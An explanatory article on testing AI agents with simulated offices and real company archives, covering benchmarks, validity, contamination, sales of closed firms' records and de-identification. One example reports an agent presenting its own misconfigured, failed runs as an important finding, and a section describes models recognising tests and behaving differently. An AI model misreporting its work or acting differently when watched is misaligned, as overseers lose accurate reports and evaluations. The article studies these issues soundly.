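# Testing AI on Real Company Data and Job-Like Tasks

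## Simulated offices, company records and how a test is judged

An AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that uses files, software and messages to carry out a task over many steps. An agent asked to move a team's unfinished work into next week's plan might open the planning software, find the unfinished items, change their dates, look up who is responsible for each one and write to those people. Researchers have tested agents on this kind of office work for several years, mostly inside companies they made up. Some evaluators now use real companies' records instead and set tasks much as an employer would.

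A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that gives it tools, memory and a workspace. When the model outputs a request for a file, the harness opens the file and returns its contents. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A score therefore reflects both, even when a league table lists only the model.

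A benchmark is a set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that researchers can compare models. Many older benchmarks pose questions with a single right answer. Agents' work is harder to mark because, as *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains, an agent interacts with its surroundings over many steps and produces unstructured output. Graders, which can be programs, models or people, often check the state of those surroundings after the agent finishes. In Anthropic's example, an agent that says it has booked a flight has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators usually repeat each task several times.

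### What a company's records hold

Office work is recorded across many separate systems. A customer database lists a firm's customers, what they bought and what they still owe. Vishwakarma, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help You at Work?*, built a made-up company called EnterpriseBench whose customer database alone has 30,195 entries, including invoices, purchase orders and support conversations. Email holds correspondence with customers and suppliers as well as internal threads. Colleagues use chat programs such as Slack to ask each other quick questions, and often to settle things that nobody writes up afterwards.

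A ticket tracker, such as Jira, keeps one entry for each fault or piece of work, with an owner, a status and comments. Design files contain drawings, screen layouts and product plans, usually in several versions, and an agent may have to interpret images to use them. A data warehouse is a large database into which a company copies data from its other systems for analysis. It can hold many millions of rows, and the hard part is often knowing which of several similar columns the firm's analysts trust.

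One event can affect all of these. A customer who never received a refund might appear as a complaint in the support system, a ticket, an argument in chat and a missing row in the data warehouse. Permissions can also change the right answer. EnterpriseBench assigns its staff to levels and limits the code repositories to certain technical teams and their managers, so the answer to "which urgent tickets am I involved with?" depends on who is asking.

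### TheAgentCompany

A simulated office is a test environment with an invented company, staff and records. The standard example is TheAgentCompany, an imaginary software start-up described in *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024). The agent gets a work computer with a browser, a code editor and a command line. It also gets an internal network of four real programs that anyone can install and run: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for tracking tasks and RocketChat for messages. Because researchers host all of this themselves, they can reset the office to the same starting point before every run.

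A language model also plays the agent's colleagues, each from a written profile that gives a name, a role and a list of projects. The agent can message them in RocketChat for information missing from the task description. In one run, the agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. The colleague suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated the task as finished without contacting her.

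Of the 175 tasks, 69 are in software engineering, 29 in human resources and 28 in project management. The rest cover administration, data science, finance and a few other areas. Xu and colleagues searched a US government database of occupations for jobs that employ many people at high pay, and left out those that need physical labour. Twenty people then spent about 3,000 hours writing and checking the tasks. They favoured work with a clear goal and a clear test of success, which made automatic scoring possible and kept the tasks fairly straightforward.

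Each task has checkpoints, which are intermediate results worth a set number of points. Short programs check most of them, for instance by looking for a file in the right place, and a language model helps to mark 51 of the tasks. The score for a task is

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0).

In one task, the agent must close a sprint, a short work period used by software teams to divide up their projects. Moving the unfinished items is worth two points, and notifying their owners is worth one. Downloading the team's code and running a script to measure how much of it the tests cover is worth two, sharing a report is worth two, and revising it after a manager's comments is worth one. An agent that moves the items, notifies the owners, and downloads the code but fails to run the script earns four of the eight points. Half the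 marks are reserved for finishing the whole task, so its score is 0.5 × 4/8, or 25%. Seven points would give about 44%, and all eight would give 100%.

Xu and colleagues got their best published result from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they added in a later revision of the paper. It passed every checkpoint on 30.3% of the tasks, scored 39.3% with partial credit, and cost more than $4 a task. Agents did better on software engineering than on administration or finance, although many people would find the programming harder. Results also depended on the harness, as GPT-4o, an older model, completed 8.6% of the tasks in one harness and 4.0% in another.

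Agents have since passed that 30%. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) adapted the same 175 tasks so that an agent could operate each program through direct commands instead of a web browser. GPT-5 completed 40.0% of the tasks with a browser and 42.3% when it had to search for the commands it needed. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 31.4% with a browser and 48.0% when the researchers gave it the right commands for each task. No real office would supply such a list, so the 48.0% is closer to an upper limit for that model than to a forecast. Still, a gain of more than sixteen points with no change of model shows how much a model's score can depend on the harness.

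Those models date from 2025, and results on another simulated office, WorkBench, suggest that newer models may score much higher. In 2024, the best agent completed 43% of WorkBench's 690 tasks. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, report 97.7% for Claude Fable 5. WorkBench is easier, with tasks built from templates, such as booking a meeting if a colleague has overdue work. Its answers have also been on the public web for two years, so models may have memorised some of them. Even so, WorkBench no longer does much to separate the best models.

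### Five degrees of realism

Office tests differ in how much of the company is real.

1. An invented company. The builders make up the firm and its records. WorkBench, for example, consists of 500 emails, 300 calendar events, 200 customers, 300 project tasks and 500 records of website traffic.
2. A world written by experts. People who have done the job create a fictional project, with its files, and then write tasks inside it. For APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Vidgen and colleagues (2026), investment-banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created the tasks, 480 in all.
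3. A company rebuilt from real records. The builders start from a real firm's papers but rewrite them, as Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, did with a drug company's donated files.
4. A de-identified real archive. The builders keep the original records and remove or alter the details that could identify people, customers or firms. Ma, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *CompanyBench*, used five years of records from one financial technology firm.
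5. Live work. The agent does a job that somebody needs done, in systems that are in use, and its mistakes have consequences. Anthropic monitors its programming agent, Claude Code, in everyday use and runs trials that compare versions of it.

Some tests mix simulated and real material. TheAgentCompany is an invented firm, but its builders filled parts of its internal network with data from real software projects, so an agent there may be working on real code. Tests also become harder to control as they move closer to live work. Anyone can reset TheAgentCompany and repeat a run exactly, but a live support desk can't replay the same customer's call ten times to measure how often the agent gets it right.

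### Construct validity and external validity

Where the records came from is only part of what makes a score informative, so the five degrees are not a ranking from worse tests to better ones.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, which needed it for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. Competence at office work can't be observed directly either. One task that TheAgentCompany classes as finance asks the agent to complete part of a tax form using documents stored in ownCloud. But Xu and colleagues found that one of their agents got stuck on many ownCloud tasks because it could not click the "x" to close a welcome pop-up. Failing the tax form for that reason is evidence of poor browsing, with almost no bearing on whether the agent understands tax.

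Tests can also overstate how useful a model is at work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) repeats an observation by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Exams reward what language models are already good at, so a high mark may exaggerate their usefulness to a law firm. Weak construct validity is common. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, in which more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or didn't define it, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

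External validity is whether a result holds outside the test setting. An agent that reliably finds the right message among WorkBench's 500 emails may not find it in a real inbox, which, as Styles and Miller note, has thousands of old messages and spam. They call their completion rates an optimistic estimate of how agents would do in practice. Test rules can also distort results. Most benchmarks stop an agent at some limit, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that if most failures are runs cut short, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large jump in the score. In that case, a firm that let its agents run longer would see quite different results.

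A test built on real records would fix the undersized inbox, but it could just as easily contain badly written tasks or wrong answer keys, which can change scores considerably. When Styles and Miller rechecked WorkBench, they found instructions that read "more than" where the answer key was sometimes based on "less than". They also found a question about who had the fewest overdue tasks, for which the answer key could never include someone with none. The same GPT-4 model scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the corrected one.

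Real records don't guarantee a realistic task either. If an evaluator asks why a product launch slipped, and a message in the company's real chat archive contains the words "launch slipped because", the task tests keyword search. The choice of files can also affect scores. Hua and Lian found that scores on the same company's records varied depending on which expert had picked the files for the agent.

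External validity is, if anything, the harder of the two to get from real data, because a real archive comes from a particular firm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns experiments on people who use AI, advises readers to treat a single study as informative about one specific configuration of users, tasks, organisation and AI system. The same caution applies to tests of AI agents on company data. An agent may do well at a firm whose staff write everything down in Slack and Jira, but that would be weak evidence of how it would do at a hospital where people settle things by phone.

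## Why evaluators are turning to company records

Inventing a company is much easier than getting a real one's records, because firms don't want to share their internal messages. *CorporateBench* (Labutov, 2026) therefore builds its test around four made-up firms. Other evaluators use real records despite the difficulty. Some of their reasons are better supported than others, and several apply just as well to a carefully invented company.

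### Invented tasks are often too tidy

In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier tests of agents are narrow, "highly contrived" and limited to simple tasks. Their own benchmark shows how hard these faults are to fix. Its contributors spent five to ten days on each imaginary project, producing the emails, spreadsheets and slides that a real one would generate. But 422 of the 480 tasks they then wrote require only a message in reply, and the other 58 require a file. One short example requires a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, and its writer had already made the decisions that call for judgement by specifying which share price and which accounts to use.

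Vidgen and colleagues also made sure that each project contained every file its tasks required. This was sensible, because otherwise an agent could fail just because a file was missing, but real companies may not have every file a task requires. At the financial technology firm behind CompanyBench, Ma and colleagues found agents searching for official documents that did not exist, using up their search budget, and then submitting a guess or nothing.

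Real requests also leave things out. *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax-work test from Surge AI, a company that sells AI training data, includes a client called Anna who asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting that rule around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed. A grader that checked only the answer to Anna's question would have given the agent full marks.

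Still, a tax adviser could make up a case like Anna's without using any client's papers, and some evaluators deliberately make their invented data messy. *Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026) describes a benchmark that spreads each task over at least two database systems, with identifiers that don't match and important values buried in free text. Labutov's largest invented firm has 10,000 employees, and the five models in that study did progressively worse as the document collection approached a realistic size. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates nine-hour workdays at 56 made-up companies, each with nine business systems and 15 colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2 got 69.6% of the workdays entirely right, but 13 of the 18 models got fewer than 20% right.

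The builders of an invented test can make it large, messy and hard, but they can't include problems they haven't thought of. A real archive contains years of shortcuts, abandoned projects and badly named columns that nobody planned as a test. This is probably the best argument for real records, although the evidence for it is still indirect. Hua and Lian found that agents do worse when they have to search everything an employee can see than when an expert picks a few files for them. Both versions of the test used the same company's records, so the result doesn't show whether realistic invented records would have worked as well.

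### Test scores have risen faster than economic effects

In January 2026, the best agent in Vidgen and colleagues' paper passed 24.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks. Mercor, which runs the test, now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on its *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard. The newer figure comes from a revised set of tasks, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the rise is still very large. The higher score doesn't establish that agents can now do three quarters of a junior banker's job.

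Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, discuss this gap between scores and economic impact. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and they give three explanations:

1. Evaluators often design benchmarks to show how far new models have improved on old ones. A rise from 30% to 60% shows progress without showing whether an employer would accept either model's work.
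2. Benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade, which leaves out much of what people do at work.
3. Developers sometimes train models for the benchmark, much as a school might teach its students to pass the SAT.

An earlier Epoch essay, *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, blames rapid progress, which made tests obsolete sooner than their builders expected. A commentary on the essay adds that language-model researchers in 2016 rarely thought of their systems as doing economically useful work, so they may have settled for cheap, simple substitutes for such work.

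Epoch AI's remedy was to test models on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed picking tasks that someone does regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. Its author, Anson Ho, tried this with his own job, and the AI failed every task. Epoch then expanded the idea to 11 tasks, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

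The two best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Catching a mistake like that uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

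This suggests another reason why economic effects lag behind scores. If an employer gains little from work that somebody must check and repair, an improvement from 40% to 65% may change almost nothing, while a later, smaller improvement lets the employer hand over the task entirely. Epoch has seen this happen once, when Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try. Epoch then partly automated that step and dropped the task from the test. The 65% therefore describes work that is still difficult for models, not everything Epoch's staff do.

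A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index can show which model is ahead, but a high rank evidently doesn't mean that an employer would accept the model's work.

None of this proves that benchmarks are useless for forecasting. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that models pay a "messiness tax" when they leave the benchmark, and that the tax may be a fixed multiplier, c, on the length of task they can handle:

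length of task in real work = c × length of task on benchmarks, with c less than 1.

Suppose c is one quarter, so a model that can do eight-hour tasks on a benchmark can do only two-hour tasks in an office. If the benchmark figure doubles every six months, the office figure does too, and performance on real work would always be two doublings, or one year, behind. Benchmarks would then predict real performance quite well once somebody had measured c, which requires tests on real work.

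Benchmarks also miss many kinds of work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* summarises a study of agent benchmarks that together covered only 56.5% of work activities. The broadest, OpenAI's GDPval, covered 47.8%. Five years of records from one financial technology firm would add few of the missing activities.

Epoch's argument is a stronger case for realistic tasks and human standards than for company archives. An evaluator could hold an agent to an employee's standard in an invented office and pay experts to grade work that a program can't grade. But if the invented office is public, any developer can practise on it, which makes training for the test harder to prevent.

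### Private records are less likely to be in training data

Language models learn from text largely from the public web, so they may have memorised the answers to a published test such as WorkBench, a problem researchers call contamination. Vidgen and colleagues published all 480 of their original tasks with the scoring criteria and expert answers. This lets anyone check their work, but it also makes the later rise in scores harder to interpret.

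Ma and colleagues say that the data in CompanyBench has never been public. A model can't have memorised a Slack conversation that never left the company, so private records have an advantage over public documents such as annual reports and court filings.

Real company records have no such advantage over fictional ones. Turing, the AI data company that produced CompanyBench, makes this case for another of its products. Weichsel (2026) argues in *Introducing CEO Bench* that nobody can prove that a public company's annual report is absent from a model's training data, whereas nothing about Turing's made-up sleep brand exists outside the test. If the tasks leak, Turing can write another year of accounts or invent another company, which is easier than replacing five years of a real company's records.

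An archive is also hard to keep private once people use it as a test. Turing's website lets visitors explore CompanyBench tasks and read the agents' complete reasoning, which probably repeats some of what the agents found in the records. Publishing such material helps others check a provider's results, but it also gives future models more to learn from.

### Models may behave differently in a test

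Some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both were better at spotting tests in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats.

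Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, gives some evidence that recognition can change behaviour. The model sometimes told testers it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test, it misbehaved more often in some safety tests.

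Those experiments concerned safety, and it isn't obvious what they imply for office work. A model that detects that a task is artificial might take shortcuts because no customer is waiting for the refund, which would make it look worse than it is. It might instead take more care because a grader is likely to read the result, which would make it look better than it is.

Real records could remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. An inbox with a few hundred neat emails looks suspicious, as does a colleague whose whole life fits into a short profile. But a cleaned archive has clues of its own, such as replaced names and a company history that ends abruptly on a particular day. Reducing test recognition is currently the least well supported reason for using real records, and Ma and colleagues don't give it as a reason for building CompanyBench. To find out whether real records help,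 evaluators would have to run matching tasks in a real archive and an invented one, then check how often the models suspected a test and whether their work changed.

### The same records can be sold for training

With few changes, a good test of an agent is also a good way to train one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A benchmark already has the tasks, the workplace and the grader. Vidgen and colleagues point out that the share of criteria an agent meets can be more useful for training than a pass or fail, because it rewards partial progress.

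Turing's *AGI Advance* (2026), a company newsletter, calls CompanyBench a "benchmark and training dataset" and invites readers to request samples. Demand for such data seems strong. TechSpot reports that AI developers are buying the internal messages and documents of failed start-ups to build practice workplaces for agents, and that leaders at Anthropic have discussed spending up to $1 billion on training environments.

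This gives a data vendor a reason to publish low scores, since a benchmark that the best models fail is a good advertisement for data that might help them. The scores may still be accurate, but the choice of tasks deserves attention. Ma and colleagues published results for 64 "hard" tasks from an archive that holds hundreds of examples of employees' work. Contributors to APEX-Agents could try their draft tasks on leading models and revise the tasks in response. These are reasonable ways to find out what models can't do, but they don't give a representative sample of the work a company needs done.

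Selling the records for training also weakens the case for using them as a clean test. A developer that buys part of a company's archive can train its model on the company's tables, vocabulary and habits. Even if the vendor holds back the test tasks, that model starts with an advantage over one that wasn't trained on the company's records. Readers of a league table would need to know which developers had bought the data.

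The commercial motive applies to invented records too, as Turing also offers samples of its invented company. Evaluators with no archive to sell may also depend on data vendors. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) made the 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* with 14 specialised data partners. Competitors can't copy a private archive, though any of them could hire experts to invent another sleep brand.

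### How far the move has gone

Only a few tests use a real company's records, and fewer still leave them largely as its staff made them. CompanyBench leaves them that way except for removing personal details, but WorkWorlds does not. Epoch uses its own work, but gives each model background for particular tasks rather than the organisation's whole archive.

Other evaluators use real work without a company archive. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes how Upwork, a freelance marketplace, tested agents on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to the client's satisfaction. The tasks in *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) span several business programs and draw on the ways people use Zapier, a service that connects such programs.

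Meanwhile, evaluators keep inventing companies. Of the 33 projects in APEX-Agents, 22 involve only fictional organisations. Surge AI built CoreCraft, an imaginary seller of computer hardware, and included incomplete records for agents to handle. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) contains 555 tasks in customer-management software, each with its own executable checks on what the agent does and which records it changes. Turing announced its invented sleep brand less than a month after CompanyBench, so even the vendor with the best-known real archive treats real and invented companies as complementary.

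| Test | Source of the company or work | What the agent works with |
|---|---|---|
| CompanyBench | Real financial technology firm, with personal details removed | Data warehouse, policy documents, Slack, Jira, email, customer support |
| WorkWorlds | Real drug company, with records rewritten | Regulatory, manufacturing, quality and supplier files |
| Epoch's tests | Epoch's own work | Background and examples for 11 tasks |
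| Upwork's tests | Completed freelance jobs | Individual client assignments |
| AutomationBench | Patterns of use on Zapier | Customer databases, inboxes, calendars, messages |
| CEO Bench | Invented sleep brand | Accounts, contracts, payroll, board papers, Slack |
| CoreCraft | Invented hardware retailer | Customers, orders, tickets, Slack |
| ORGWorld | 56 invented companies | Nine business systems, a handbook, simulated colleagues |

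Chat, tickets, email and databases are the best-documented real records in use. CompanyBench alone has 148 million database rows and millions of Slack messages and Jira tickets. Design files are much harder to find, and Ma and colleagues don't list any. The nearest equivalent is Epoch's graphics task, in which Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of the group's style and still produced a cluttered chart. That task tests whether a model can follow a house style, not whether an agent can find the right drawing in years of a product team's files, where each drawing has several versions and there is no note of which one the company built.

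## How company archives are obtained and cleaned

The easiest records for evaluators to get are their own. Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, and the people who set the tasks already knew what good answers looked like. But a research group does only a few kinds of work, so anyone who wants records of airline scheduling or drug manufacturing has to get them from other organizations.

Some companies donate their files, as the drug company behind WorkWorlds did. Hua and Lian then rewrote those files. Evaluators may also find a partner company that is still in business. Its staff can explain which of two customer tables their analysts trust, and they can judge an agent's work. But the company has to protect its current customers, which limits what it can share.

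Another source is the logs of an agent that a company's employees already use. The harness can record each request, the files the agent opened and the user's corrections. The requests are in employees' own words and omit whatever they forgot to mention, and the corrections often show the right answer. AutomationBench comes close to this approach by drawing on how people use Zapier. However, agent logs leave out any job that employees didn't think an agent could do.

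Evaluators can also buy an archive, usually from a company that is closing. This was rare until 2026, when it became a business.

### Enron and Avocado

Researchers were studying company email long before AI developers began paying for it. The best-known collection comes from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The US energy regulator published the emails in 2003 during an investigation. A version from Carnegie Mellon University has about half a million messages from about 150 people, mostly senior managers. Enron's employees hadn't agreed to the publication, and some messages contained social security numbers. In 2013, the software company Nuix removed more than 10,000 items with private, health or financial information from one copy of the collection.

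"Avocado" is a made-up name for a real information technology company that closed. In 2015 the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data to researchers, released emails from 279 of the company's accounts. Researchers must sign an agreement to use them. By contrast, anyone can download Enron's emails, so language models have probably seen them in training, which makes them a poor choice for a test that should be new to the model. Both collections consist mainly of email, so an evaluator couldn't use either to check whether an agent can match a customer's complaint to the right payment in a database.

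### The trade in closed companies' archives

In April 2026, Forbes reported that cielo24, a transcription and captioning company, had sold its records as it closed down. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* reproduces much of the story. The sale covered 13 years of Slack messages, Jira tickets, emails and Google Drive files. It brought in "hundreds of thousands of dollars" when the chief executive, Shanna Johnson, didn't know how she would pay the company's bills. Fast Company's *Shuttered startups are selling old Slack chats and emails to AI companies* (2026) and several other articles draw on the Forbes report, so they don't independently confirm it.

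Johnson had help from SimpleClosure, which handles payroll, taxes and other paperwork for startups that are shutting down. SimpleClosure then launched Asset Hub, where those startups can sell their code, Slack archives and email. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* cites Forbes as reporting payouts of $10,000 to $100,000 per company, in nearly 100 deals over a year. Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* puts the total at more than $1 million. If the total was only slightly more than that, the average deal brought in little more than $10,000, and cielo24's payment was exceptional.

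The business has grown since then. By October, Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals and SimpleClosure expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder, Keelan Miskell, got about $25,000 for the code of his cryptocurrency startup and was waiting for another payment, probably about $15,000, for the company's data from Google, Notion, Slack and Figma. Figma is a design program, so design files are sold too, though published tests hardly use them.

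Buyers also approach companies that haven't failed. Mercor offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its Slack messages, code, project records and meeting transcripts eight days after Warmly announced that a larger firm would acquire it, according to 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). Warmly's chief executive refused. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) reports that data brokers have quoted other companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million. These fees were quoted in sales pitches and are far higher than what most closed startups seem to have received.

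The price of an archive depends on its contents as well as its size. Nick Heiner of Surge AI told MIT Technology Review that a Slack archive full of varied, detailed conversations can fetch more than another firm's chat, email and calendar records combined. The article from 财联社 explains why linked records are valuable. For example, a ticket might report that an employee can't log in, with engineers discussing the cause in Slack, an email giving the solution, and the code history containing the fix. An agent could learn the whole job from those four records, and an evaluator could turn them into a task with a known answer.

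Most of the reported buyers want the data for training. Surge AI uses it to build practice workplaces for reinforcement learning, and SpaceX has informally discussed buying failed startups' records to train its Grok models (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*). Testing comes up less often. Ali Ansari of micro1 told Forbes that developers need the "noise" of real workplaces to test models accurately. He has an obvious interest in this claim, since micro1 sells AI developers a mock holding company for agents to practise in. MIT Technology Review noted that no company had published tests comparing training on real company data with the alternatives.

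### The sale of Spirit Airlines' records

The largest known sale began after Spirit Airlines, a US carrier, stopped flying in May 2026. Google won a bankruptcy auction for the airline's business records with a $10 million bid, beating Mercor's $7.5 million. According to *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026), the records include about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, along with financial databases, audits, presentations and project documents.

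Accounts of the Spirit Airlines archive differ. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a November court filing that lists about 1.9 billion emails, nearly 20 times the earlier figure. Bomey reported that the sale excluded passenger profiles and frequent-flyer information, but *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) reported that it included booking and frequent-flyer information. The terms changed during the negotiations, which may explain some of the differences.

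In September micro1 tried to outbid Google for an airline's records, offering $12.5 million. Shao (2026) reports in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* that micro1 told the court it had completed more than 50 data transactions in the previous 45 days, but didn't name the sellers or the AI developers it supplied. The judge still approved the sale to Google on 17 November. Google's lawyers had told the court's privacy ombudsman that the company would use the de-identified records to train AI models. An evaluator could build a very good test from an airline's complete records, but Google would have an advantage on it because its models would have trained on the same records.

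### Cleaning an archive

Cleaning usually starts with deciding what to leave out. Google agreed not to take Spirit employees' health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, or identity documents. Leaving out a whole category is safer than cleaning every file in it, but evaluators then can't set tasks that depend on those files.

Next, the people cleaning the data have to find the identifying details in what remains. Customer databases are fairly easy to search because names, addresses and account numbers have their own columns. Software can also find email addresses and phone numbers by their format. Names in ordinary writing are harder to find, and this generally requires a language model or a smaller program trained to label them. The same customer might appear as "Joan Whitlock" in an invoice, "Joanie" in chat and "JW" in a spreadsheet, and her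 name might also be part of a file name. Screenshots and recorded meetings need searching too.

Even very good software leaves a lot behind in a large archive. Suppose there are 100 million emails, each containing one name, and the software finds 99.9% of the names:

names missed = 100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000.

Cleaners replace each name with a fictional one instead of blacking it out, because many tasks would be impossible if an agent couldn't tell who had asked for what. They keep a mapping table that lists every original beside its replacement. The same person should get the same new name everywhere, and each customer number should change in the same way in every system. Anyone who gets hold of the mapping table can reverse the cleaning, so the seller has to destroy it or store it well away from the archive.

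The contract for Spirit's records requires the cleaners to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that records that referred to one another before cleaning must still do so afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *Spirit Airlines data*, also found that the contract lets Google choose the cleaning firm, makes Google pay for the cleaning, and requires the result to be reasonably satisfactory to Google. Google had a strong interest in keeping the records linked, because the links make them useful.

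For example, suppose a customer complains in chat that her refund hasn't arrived. A ticket contains her name and customer number, and a row in the payments database shows that the refund failed because her card had expired. The agent's task is to find out why she hasn't been paid.

| Record | Original | Consistent replacement | Inconsistent replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Joan Whitlock is still waiting for her refund | Ruth Hale is still waiting for her refund | Ruth Hale is still waiting for her refund |
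| Ticket | Joan Whitlock, customer 48213 | Ruth Hale, customer 70956 | Carol Dean, customer 70956 |
| Database row | Customer 48213, refund failed, card expired | Customer 70956, refund failed, card expired | Customer 31178, refund failed, card expired |

If the replacements are consistent, the agent can search the tickets for Ruth Hale, find her customer number and look up the payment. If they are inconsistent, no ticket mentions Ruth Hale, and even an agent that found the right ticket would get stuck because customer 70956 has no row in the database. The grader would record a failure on a task that no employee could have done either.

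If the software had also given the name Ruth Hale to another customer whose refund went through, the agent might make a worse mistake and report that the first Ruth Hale had been paid. That would look like carelessness by the agent, and only someone who traced the answer back through the original records would discover that the shared name had caused it.

Cleaners sometimes shift dates to make events harder to recognise, which can cause similar trouble. If they move tickets 30 days earlier and payments 90 days earlier, a refund could appear to fail before the customer asked for it. The simplest safeguard is to have a person solve every task using only the cleaned records before any agent attempts it.

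### Details that identify people without naming them

Some messages identify people even after every name is replaced. Only a handful of people could have written an email about telling Spirit's board that flights would stop on Saturday. Everyone on the team might recognise a complaint about a colleague's cancer treatment. Cleaners can delete such passages, make them vaguer or rewrite them.

Cleaning company records can damage the tasks built on them. If a cleaner changes "the Denver contract" to "a contract", an agent may be unable to tell which of five contracts a manager meant. Law360's *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns* reports experts' doubts about how useful the airline's records would be if cleaners removed too much personal information. Rewriting a record can also change a task's right answer, so anyone who edits a record has to check each task that uses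 it.

The last step is to check whether someone could still identify the people in the archive. One common measure is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its potentially identifying details with at least k − 1 others. If a staff table lists job and city, and 12 flight attendants are in Denver, each of their records matches 11 others. If the table lists only one payroll manager there, k is 1 for the whole table, and anyone who knows who managed payroll in Denver can find that person's record. The measure works much worse for email because almost every long message contains some combination of details that no other message has.

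Reviewers can also test the archive by trying to identify people in it, for instance by comparing it with news reports and employees' public profiles. In its bid for Spirit's records, micro1 offered to give an independent reviewer 1% of the cleaned material before passing anything on. In the example of 100 million emails, the reviewer would get a million emails containing about 1,000 of the 100,000 missed names. That would be enough to estimate how often the cleaning had failed, but about 99,000 names would remain in emails that nobody had checked.

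Keeping records linked also makes people easier to identify. If every message by one employee carries the same invented name, a reader can gradually work out that person's job, city, holidays and quarrels. Using a new name in every message would protect the employee much better but ruin the archive for testing. This trade-off is the main reason to doubt sellers who promise records that are both completely anonymous and as useful as the originals.

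### Consent, confidentiality and the law

Employees rarely get a say when a company sells their messages. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to the startup sales because the records concern "identifiable people". The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that employers should get workers' express consent, although no US federal law forbids such sales. The money typically goes to senior creditors and investors rather than employees.

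Sellers and buyers mostly reply that they remove personal information. SimpleClosure promises to do so before a sale, and Google's spokesperson said a third party would scrub Spirit's records before Google received them. Johnson told Forbes she liked the idea of cielo24's data living on and helping other people.

Removing names, if it works, keeps employees from being identified, but it doesn't mean they consented to the use of their work. An employee may not want years of her work to help build an agent that does her job, even with her name removed.

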